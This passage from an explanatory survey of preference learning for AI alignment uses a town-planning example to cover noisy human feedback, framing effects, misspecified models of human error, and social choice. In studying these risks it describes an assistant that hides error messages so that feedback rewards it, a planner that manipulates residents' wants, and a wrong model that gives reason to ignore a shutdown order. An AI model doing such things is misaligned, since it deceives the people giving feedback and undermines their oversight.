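Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and when asked in a window to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The changes were most common when a person's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This fits the noisy-choice model, in which people answer inconsistently when one option is only slightly better than the other. It also creates a difficulty for ReQueST, which used simulated users whose answers never varied. Its uncertain queries cluster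 around the borderline between good and bad, where human answers are likely to be least stable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, studied 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated questions, with more changes when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people appeared to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. A planner should perhaps follow a considered change of mind and ignore a change caused by tiredness, but it can't distinguish the two from a list of choices. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both.

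Asking again helps when the errors are random. Suppose a resident prefers the park but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The council asks her on five separate days and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of the answers are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

Five answers therefore reduce the risk of error from 20% to about 6%. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the other four add no information.

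### When the question moves the answer

Repetition doesn't remove an error that all the answers share. Suppose each of the five questionnaires opens with a page about families leaving town to find work. Xing's model adds a separate term for influences of this kind, such as the order or format of a question:

log-odds of choosing the park = η + β × (lead of the park)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing the park and the probability of choosing the port. A resident who picks the park 80% of the time has log-odds of about 1.4. If the opening page contributes η = −1.8, her log-odds fall to about −0.4, and she picks the park about 40% of the time. The majority of five answers is then wrong about 68% of the time. With 101 answers, it is wrong about 98% of the time, so asking more questions only makes the council more confident in the wrong plan.

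The council could give half the questionnaires an opening page that pushes equally hard the other way. The resident would pick the park 96% of the time on those and 68% of the time overall, so the majority of a large number of answers would again favour the park. This correction works only for influences the council has noticed and can reverse. If every question includes a more attractive drawing of the port, the preference model can fit the answers perfectly by giving the port a higher score, and the fit would not show that part of the score is due to the drawing.

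Open conversation is harder to balance because the interviewer decides along the way what to raise and how much to say about it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured the effect of a short conversation. 200 US adults read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each one, they wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before responding to the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without promoting any value or recommending a decision.

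Compared with the readers, the people who chatted shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect (d = 0.37–0.51). The difference had largely disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not reliably predict how far they moved, so a council couldn't rely on residents' opinions of an interviewer to judge how much it had influenced them.

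The conversation may not have caused the shift, because the chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Rahman and colleagues also did not score which course of action people recommended, so the shift in stated values may not have changed any decision. Still, all three chatbots moved people in much the same direction, so if a similar shift occurred in the harbour town, interviewing more residents would not average it out. To check for one, the council could interview some residents, give others a fixed text, and ask both groups the same questions that day and again a week later.

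### Facts missing from the forecast

People judge a future by what they can see of it and fill in the rest with assumptions. If the forecasts leave out floods, the shopkeeper near the river assumes a 10% flood risk under either plan, although the port would raise it to 40%. She then values the port at 7.2 and the park at 5.4, and with β at 1, she picks the port about 86 times in 100. If the forecasts included the true risk, she would value the port at 4.8 and pick it about 35 times in 100. Asking her neighbours doesn't correct the error if they make the same assumption.

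Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a log without errors may mean that it changed nothing or hid a failed installation. If the user assumes the best, her feedback trains the assistant to hide errors.

More generally, standard training on such feedback favours the behaviour that looks best to the person giving it. Lang and colleagues define overestimation as how much better a history looks than it is, which is 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4 for the port. They prove that when the behaviour that looks best is not the best, it has at least one of two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

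- **Deceptive inflation** means that the system's behaviour increases overestimation. A planner trained on the residents' answers would favour plans whose harms fall outside the forecasts.
- **Overjustification** means that the system gives up something of real value to make a better impression. For example, the planner might spend part of the park's upkeep budget on brochures about how well the park is kept.

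Neither fault requires the system to have a goal of deceiving anyone. ReQueST's highest-scored queries don't solve the problem either, because the shopkeeper would label the forecast of the busy port good. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on people recognising unsafe situations, or at least ones close to them. They warn that future systems may interfere with the feedback they receive in ways people cannot recognise.

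A possible remedy is to include the person's assumptions in the preference model. Suppose the planner is given the shopkeeper's assumed flood risk of 10% and the value of a flooded home to her, which is 0. It can then calculate that a dry home near the port is worth 7.2 / 0.9 = 8 to her, recalculate the port's value at the true risk, and recommend the park. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that this kind of correction can improve results.

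However, they also show that some ambiguity can remain even when the planner knows exactly what the person believes. Suppose the planner doesn't know how bad a flood would be for the shopkeeper. If a flooded home were worth 3 to her, a dry home near the port would have to be worth about 7.7 to produce the same apparent value of 7.2. At the true risk, the port would then be worth 0.6 × 7.7 + 0.4 × 3 ≈ 5.8, more than the park's 5.4. She would give the same answers to forecasts that leave out floods under either set of values, but the better plan would be different. To tell which values she holds, the council would have to ask her about a future in which her home floods.

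## Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

A council that asks good questions still has to interpret the answers. Suppose it asks a resident of the harbour town four questions about the riverbank, and she picks the port in three of them. Under the noisy-choice model, the port's lead in utility is ln 3 / β, which depends on the β the planner assumes.

| Assumed β | Port's inferred lead | What the assumption means |
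|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | She makes many mistakes, even when one plan is clearly better |
| 5 | 0.22 | She makes many mistakes only when the plans are nearly equal |
| −1 | −1.10 | She tends to pick the plan she likes less |

Four answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but even if she gave four million and three-quarters favoured the port, the same three possibilities would remain. If β is 1 or 5, she prefers the port. If β is −1, she prefers the park and usually chooses against her own wishes. No engineer would assume that β is −1, but the reason for rejecting it is a belief about what people are like, which her answers do not support.

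### Splitting behaviour into goals and errors

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can establish little about those goals. They describe a person as having goals and a way of choosing that turns those goals into actions. The way of choosing includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both the goals and the way of choosing from it.

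To rule out a mere shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any goals at all fit the behaviour. The proof is short: for any goals, there is a possible way of choosing that ignores them and produces exactly the behaviour observed. The resident's answers, for example, have at least four explanations:

| Her goals | Her way of choosing |
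|---|---|
| She prefers the port by 1.10 | She usually picks the better plan (β = 1) |
| She prefers the park by 1.10 | She usually picks the worse plan (β = −1) |
| She doesn't care about either plan | She says "port" three times in four out of habit |
| She wants to give exactly the answers she gave | She always does what she wants |

There is a general recipe for the explanation with opposite goals. Write R for a person's goals and p for the way of choosing, so that p(R) is the behaviour. Let −R be the opposite goals, and let −p be a way of choosing that treats any goals as if they were their opposites. The two reversals cancel:

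(−p)(−R) = p(R)

For every explanation of a person's choices as fairly sensible, there is therefore another that fits the same choices equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and is just as reliably wrong. This is a more serious problem than a score's lack of a natural unit or zero, because switching between the two explanations reverses the ranking of the plans, while changing the unit or zero doesn't affect it.

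### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule would pick out a person's real goals. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the way of choosing. Their argument has four steps:

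1. A short program can calculate a person's behaviour from any explanation that fits it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. "She has no goals and simply behaves this way" adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Neither does "she wants to do exactly what she does". Both are therefore among the simplest explanations.
3. The twin with opposite goals adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.
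4. A sensible explanation probably needs extra information, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture that the authors support with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's goals would have to include the size of the error for each product. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and hearing an argument changes some people's minds about whether a choice was rational.

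If the conjecture is wrong, a rule that favours simplicity might avoid the explanations without real goals, but it still could not distinguish the resident who wants the port from her twin who wants the park. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

People nevertheless work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what a reasonable choice looks like. They call these normative assumptions. Their result shows that a planner's designers have to supply some assumptions, not that the planner can't learn preferences. This raises the question of how accurate those assumptions must be.

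### How much a wrong model of error costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both a very bad worst case and grounds for optimism. The worst case applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They proved that for any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the behaviour at precisely the recorded actions. Real biases are unlikely to match the recorded actions so exactly.

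They then proved that, under a further condition, better models of people do lead to better inferences:

average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of a person's choices, measured by KL divergence. The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition. Roughly, this condition means that if an action loses its appeal as an outcome becomes more valuable to a person, it must not regain that appeal as the value rises further. Many natural biases appear to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

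Their experiments support the optimistic result. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred preferences. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before reaching pads off to one side.

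The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and tried to infer the pad's location from its behaviour. They first modelled the pilot as nearly perfect, then moved the model step by step towards the imitation. Their estimate of the location improved along the way, with no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate. The test was easy because the only unknown preference was one number, the position of the pad, and because every change to the model brought it closer to the truth. Correcting one human bias in a model but leaving another in place might not improve it.

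### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions leave the inferred ranking intact. Under the noisy-choice model, a wrong β does not change the ranking as long as it is positive. This is why the resident's inferred preference is for the port whether β is 1 or 5. The noisy-choice model also identifies the best course of action for a broader group of people, those who might take any action but take the best one most often. Assuming that people always choose perfectly gives no such guarantee if they depart from perfection in any way.

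The guarantee for β holds only if β is the same for all of a person's choices. Suppose the resident compares the port with the park when she is alert, with β at 5, and the park with a derelict wharf when she is tired, with β at 1. She picks the port over the park three times in four, and the park over the wharf equally often. A planner that assumes β is always 1 infers that she values the port 1.10 more than the park and the park 1.10 more than the wharf, although the first difference is really only 0.22. It then rates an even chance of the port or the wharf as equal to getting the park for certain. For the resident, the gamble is worse by 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.44. If the planner combines many residents' answers under the same assumption, it can also mistake differences between people for noise.

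Errors about what a person believes can do much more damage. The shopkeeper, who assumes a 10% flood risk under either plan, picks the port about 86 times in 100, a lead of 1.8 with β at 1. Suppose the planner knows that she values a dry home at 8 near the port and 6 near the park, and wants to infer w, the value she places on a flooded home. It wrongly assumes that she knows the port's true flood risk of 40%:

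(0.6 × 8 + 0.4w) − (0.9 × 6 + 0.1w) = 1.8, so w = 8

The true value is 0. The planner concludes that she would like a flooded home as much as a dry one beside a busy port, so it has no reason to protect her from floods.

The planner still infers that w is 8 if it makes a much smaller mistake, such as assuming that she puts the port's flood risk at 11% instead of 10%. She believes that floods are equally likely under both plans, so w cancels out of her comparison and her choices contain no information about it. If the planner assumes that she thinks the risks differ, it calculates a value for w from choices that don't depend on w.

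*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct assumption of this kind need not produce a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between two sets of preferences on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of all possible ways of acting, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means that the rankings are unrelated. For the standard models, the distance between true and inferred preferences can reach about 0.5, however small the error about what will follow from an action.

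The same is true of an error in the discount factor, which measures how much less a person cares about next year than about this year. Suppose a resident values next year at 0.9 of this year. If she liked the park's opening year 9 points more and its second year 10 points less, her choices would not change, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A planner that uses a factor of 0.95 would count this change as a loss of 0.5, which is the park's entire original lead over the port. The planner can't tell from her choices which set of preferences she has, and larger swings between the two years would cause larger errors.

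These results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, who found that short-sightedness reduces accuracy only in proportion to its size. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of preferences fits a person's behaviour best, which excludes cases like the park's two years. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true in practice and that strong log-concavity may not hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring error by the difference between two lists of numbers, because two lists can be close and still rank everything in opposite order. A planner acts on the ranking, so Skalse and Abate's measure suits it better. However, their theorems concern the worst case, and they acknowledge that prior knowledge about what people want could exclude some bad cases.

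If the planner assumes that the shopkeeper puts the port's risk at 11%, raising w from 0 to 8 changes the predicted share of port answers only from 84.8% to 85.8%. A planner that kept track of its uncertainty would notice that it can learn almost nothing about floods from her answers. If it assumes 40%, the same change in w raises the predicted share from 35% to 86%, so the planner becomes confident of the wrong value. Both mistakes lead to the same estimate, but the large one is more dangerous in this example.

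### Supplying assumptions about human error

The most direct remedy is to model people's errors explicitly. Designers can build short-sightedness or false beliefs into the model and estimate their strength along with the person's goals. If this is done well, mistakes can provide evidence about those goals. A resident who never made mistakes would pick the port every time, whether its lead was 0.1 or 5. If a resident errs more often when the plans are close, the error rate also indicates the size of the lead. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan and others (2021) in which knowing the type of a person's irrationality made inference more accurate than it would have been with a perfect chooser.

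Designers can also learn how people err from tasks with known goals, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. The council could pay residents to play a game in which some options earn larger prizes. If a resident picks the better option in three of four rounds when it leads by 0.22, her β is 5, and a positive β also rules out the twin who wants the opposite. Economists use known goals similarly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. But if researchers can assume that a serving player wants to win the game, they can infer the player's beliefs more easily.

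The weak point is assuming that what holds in the game also holds at the riverbank. The resident may choose carefully between prizes but carelessly between forecasts for twenty years ahead, and nobody has a record of her true utilities for such forecasts to check against. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

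People's errors also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation, not how the other actions rank, which a planner needs to know when the favourite is unavailable. If the person also follows the noisy-choice model, an observer can bound the error in the inferred preferences, with a bound that depends on how often the person visits each situation. But to follow that model exactly, the person would already have to know the value of every action.

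### Combining several kinds of evidence

A planner could also compare a resident's choices with her stated reasons, the outcomes she experienced and how she reached her decisions. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other data, although they don't analyse how much this would help. Stated reasons would correct many ordinary misunderstandings, such as the shopkeeper's about floods, but they can't remove the basic ambiguity, because speech is behaviour too. The twin who always chooses against her wishes could also say the opposite of what she means. The planner must therefore assume something about speech, such as that people usually try to tell the truth when they have no reason to lie.

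Records of outcomes can help separate bias from circumstances. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated people who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Suppose a resident enjoys 80% of her visits to the riverside market but registers only half of the good ones. She concludes that the market is good 40% of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased resident for whom it really is good 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that nobody can distinguish two such people from their choices alone, however long the record. In their simulations, the best possible classifier of choices did no better than chance, while an observer who also saw the outcomes learned to tell the two apart.

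They also tested what an observer can learn by interfering. Some simulated people had confirmation bias: the more they expected success, the more likely they were to register a failure as a success. When the observer made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased people abandoned it and biased people kept choosing it. After 16 rounds of forced choices, or 27 rounds of free choices, the observer could use this difference to identify the bias about 95% of the time if both types were equally common.

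The test would not work on the resident at the market. She registers every bad visit correctly, so extra bad visits would affect her just as they would the unbiased resident in the poorer market. The study had no human participants. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether and limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented. Even if a test identified a bias, the planner would still need a way to correct it.

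An observer could try to examine the decision process itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She makes the same call in both cases, but reaches it by different steps. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read those steps, as long as the names in the program meant what they appeared to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

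### Keeping several explanations open

A planner that can't identify the right explanation could assign each one a probability. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to β = 1 and 0.05 to β = −1. The port's expected lead is then 0.95 × 1.10 − 0.05 × 1.10 = 0.99, so the planner still favours the port but keeps a record of how it could be wrong. This is safer than treating one model of error as certain because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A wrong model can also give a planner a mistaken reason to ignore an order to shut down.

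However, more answers of the same kind won't change these probabilities, because both explanations predict that the resident will pick the port three times in four. The planner therefore keeps the probabilities its designers gave it. If they make no assumptions, it can't avoid a large risk. When the port may be better or worse than the other plan by 1.10, choosing either plan outright risks losing 1.10, and tossing a coin loses 0.55 on average, whichever is better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: whatever a planner does without assumptions about human error, there are preferences for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible plan would.

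A further difficulty is that an unlikely explanation can dominate the decision if the planner could score very well under it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that can change what people want. Suppose the park is worth 6.7 to the residents, and the planner could spend part of the park's budget on a campaign that makes them crave a cheap fountain. By their present goals, the park would then be worth 6.6. The planner gives a probability of 0.05 to the idea that whatever people want after such a campaign is what they truly wanted all along, in which case the fountain is worth 10:

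0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6.6 = 6.77

The planner runs the campaign, although it considers the justification almost certainly false. If the probability were 0.02, it would not run the campaign, because the total would be about 6.67. Designers could set the probability that low or exclude goals that the planner creates, but the residents' behaviour can't show whether they should, because it fits every explanation the planner is considering.

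## Combining the preferences of many people

Even if the harbour planner had accurate data on what each resident wants, it would still have to choose one use for the riverbank, and the residents disagree. Suppose 60% of them slightly prefer the port, valuing it at 0.6 and the park at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% live next to the site of the new quays and value the port at 0 and the park at 1.

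| | Larger port | Riverside park |
|---|---|---|
| Port supporters (60%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The port wins a vote by 60 to 40, although the park's average utility is nearly twice as high. An average needs more information than a vote because it depends on how much each person would gain or lose, not only on how many people are on each side.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Arrow's theorem

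The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. His theorem, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use to justify their own measure of welfare, has three conditions:

- Each resident's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each resident has a utility function.
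- The planner's preferences on behalf of the town meet the same conditions.
- If every resident is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

A planner that meets all three must rank plans by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, where w₁ is the weight it gives to the first resident's utility u₁, and so on:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The third condition means that the planner's score for a lottery can depend only on the residents' utilities for it. The other two mean that a coin toss between two lotteries gives each resident the average of two utilities and gives the planner the average of two scores. The planner's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The three conditions don't determine the weights, which could even be zero or negative unless the council also requires the planner to prefer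 a plan that some residents prefer and nobody opposes.

Kenneth Arrow had published a more discouraging theorem in 1951. He looked for a rule that turns the residents' rankings of the plans into a ranking for the whole town, and he set conditions that seem hard to give up:

- The rule works for any rankings the residents might have, and the town's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every resident prefers one plan to another, the town does too.
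- The town's ranking of two plans depends only on how the residents rank those two.
- No resident gets their way on every pair of plans whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more plans, no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail by producing a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose a third of the town ranks the port first, then the park, then an empty riverbank. Another third ranks the park first, then the empty riverbank, then the port. The last third ranks the empty riverbank first, then the port, then the park. Two-thirds of the town then prefer the port to the park, two-thirds prefer the park to the empty riverbank, and two-thirds prefer the empty riverbank to the port.

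Harsanyi's sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses strengths of preference and assumes that they can be compared between people. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if the rule uses everyone's utilities but cannot compare one person's with another's. To choose Harsanyi's weights, the council has to make that comparison and decide how much a point on a neighbour's scale counts against a point on a port supporter's. In the town, the park has the higher total as long as a neighbour's point counts for more than 0.15 times as much as a supporter's.

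Researchers often set the scales by convention. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, describe two common choices. One makes each person's utilities add up to 1, and the park then beats the port by about 0.67 to 0.33. The other rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. A port supporter's weak preference then counts as much as a neighbour's strong one, and the port wins by 0.6 to 0.4, as in a vote. Both conventions sound fair, but they lead to different plans, and neither measures how much the residents would actually gain or lose.

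### What happens when designers pool the answers

Most preference models are trained without anyone choosing how much weight to give each person's preferences. Designers collect comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores to them, as if one person had given all the answers. The noisy-choice model shows the effect of this in the town.

| Share who pick the port | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
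| Port supporters | 52% | 88% |
| Neighbours | 27% | 0% |
| All residents | 42% | 53% |

With β at 1, the pooled answers favour the park. The port supporters care so little that they choose almost at random, while the neighbours' stronger feelings show in their answers. With β at 20, the neighbours pick the park every time, and the port supporters also choose fairly reliably. The neighbours care ten times as much, but their answers can't show the full difference because they already always pick the park. The result switches from the park to the port when β passes about 16. The planner can therefore learn less about how strongly residents feel when they choose more reliably.

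Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference models trained on pooled answers with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't receive, such as who gave each answer. They proved that the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

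Under Borda counting, the choice between the port and the park can depend on a third plan that nobody wants. Suppose residents always pick the plan they prefer, and the council adds a forecast in which the riverbank stays empty. Everyone prefers the park to an empty riverbank, and the neighbours prefer an empty riverbank to the port.

| | Wins against its main rival | Wins against the empty bank | Borda count |
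|---|---|---|---|
| Larger port | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Riverside park | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The park now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the port or the park. If the council instead adds a second port design that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the original port scores 80% and the park 40%. This breaks Arrow's third condition, and whoever draws up the list of forecasts gains some control over the result.

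Pooling preferences can also hurt a minority who care strongly. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a small inconvenience but may cost the others the money they need for college.

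Average utility would be easier to learn from ratings, because fitting scores to ratings by least squares recovers the average rating. But people use the same rating scale differently, so the council would still have to decide how to compare their numbers. Comparisons give the same ranking as average utility in some cases, such as when people's disagreements are spread around the average in the same way for every option. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can itself be dangerous.

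*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the pooled score as an average of people's preferences that gives less weight to those who answer more predictably, when the differences between the options follow a normal distribution. In the paper's two-option example, 70% of people prefer one option by 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a much larger amount. The first option wins about 51% of the pooled answers, however large that amount is.

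The proposed remedy is to fit the scores to which option wins each pair, ignoring the margin. If preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In a test with simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the town when β is 20, because the town's preferences are lopsided. The port's lead is 0.44 above the average among its supporters and 0.66 below it among the neighbours.

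A preference model can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Half of their comparisons came from people judging which chatbot answer was more helpful, and half from people judging which was less harmful, but the comparisons weren't labelled to show which was which. On prompts written to trick chatbots, a standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so only 13% of the time when the researchers used the bottom end of its range as the score, and it was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful answers. When they used the average of the range instead, the rate was 32%. In the town, the council could use a similar model to see that the port's average of 0.36 includes many residents at 0.

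### How much average utility pooling can lose

Distortion measures this loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method produces. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. If the planner builds the port, the distortion is 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the distortion can get. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the noisy-choice model with the same β, and that the number of answers is unlimited. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

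D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. If each person makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to every method that gives little chance of winning to an option that loses to all the others. Borda counting never does worse than D².

| β | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for Borda counting (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

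An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 20 and the council is considering a large number of plans. One plan would save the homes of 1% of the residents, who value it at 1 and every other plan at 0. The other 99% value that plan at 0 and every other plan at about 0.001. The 1% always pick the special plan, while the 99% have such a weak preference against it that they reject it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the pooled answers split equally between any two plans. The special plan has ten times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the answers identifies it.

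A method called Nash learning from human feedback can reach the limit. It picks a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats on average in people's comparisons. For the town whose majorities went round in a circle, it would give each plan a one-third chance. Its guarantee is better than Borda counting's when β is large, because Borda's worst case is then at least about β, twice the limit. But in the divided town with β at 20, both methods choose the port, because with only two plans each follows the pooled majority.

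The gap between the methods widens when a system's choices are restricted, as in RLHF, where training usually keeps a chatbot close to its starting behaviour. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the guarantee D. The problem comes from options that appear in many comparisons but that the system can hardly ever choose. If residents mostly compare the port and the park with a covered market that the town can't afford, the learned scores mainly reflect how each plan does against the market, and can rank the port and the park wrongly. A planner that learns from forecasts of plans it can't carry out could make the same mistake.

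If each person answered every question many times, a planner could estimate everyone's utilities separately and add them up without distortion. This relies heavily on everyone having the same β. A neighbour who cares a little but chooses carefully can give the same answers as one who cares a lot but chooses less carefully. Assuming a common β therefore means deciding how to compare strengths of preference between people, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

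Ge and colleagues assume instead that people rank the options without mistakes, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features, with each person's weights adding up to 1. The distortion then depends on the number of features, however many options there are. If the planner knows the features and may choose by lottery, the best achievable distortion grows with the square root of the number of features, so using four times as many features doubles it. If the planner must pick one plan for certain, the distortion grows at least with the square of the number of features. This model suits a town that can describe its plans by a few features, such as jobs, quiet and flood risk, provided that residents trade them off at a constant rate.

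Distortion can be low for the whole population but high for a small group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the guarantee D to every group on a list drawn up in advance, at the same time, even if the groups overlap. Each person still makes only one comparison, but small groups need a larger sample. The method relies on giving different people different results, so it is less suited to decisions about something like a riverbank, which is the same for every resident. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If most members of a group have the same favourite, that group's distortion can approach 1.

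### Residents who answer strategically

So far the residents have answered honestly, but under Borda counting they can gain by lying. When the council added the empty riverbank to its list, the park beat the port by 70% to 60%. If all the port supporters claimed to prefer the empty bank to the park, the park would lose 60% of its comparisons with the empty bank. Its Borda count would fall to 40%, and the port would win with 60%. The port would still win if only slightly more than a third of its supporters lied, and they would risk little as long as the empty bank stayed well behind.

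A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues study two kinds of strategyproof rule, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features:

- **Random dictatorship** draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. An answer matters only if its author is drawn, and then the honest answer gives the best result.
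- **Voting by issues** settles each two-way question separately, by a vote in which extra support for an answer never hurts it. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the rule records only which side each person is on.

Random dictatorship would build the port with 60% probability, for an average utility of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50. That is better than a majority vote and worse than building the park. The rule's distortion has no upper limit in the worst case, because a small group may care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined data from four domains, including kidney allocation and chatbot answers. The data contained no such extreme cases, and the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare.

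Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that RLHF becomes strategyproof as people's answers become perfectly consistent, if the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Their result applies to a model that answers two-way questions with some randomness, which has the same effect on average as asking a randomly chosen person each time. A planner instead picks the highest-scoring option from a long list, and people can manipulate that choice by lying about the runners-up. The result therefore doesn't protect the harbour planner, whose pooled scores still invite lying.

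### When residents disagree about the facts

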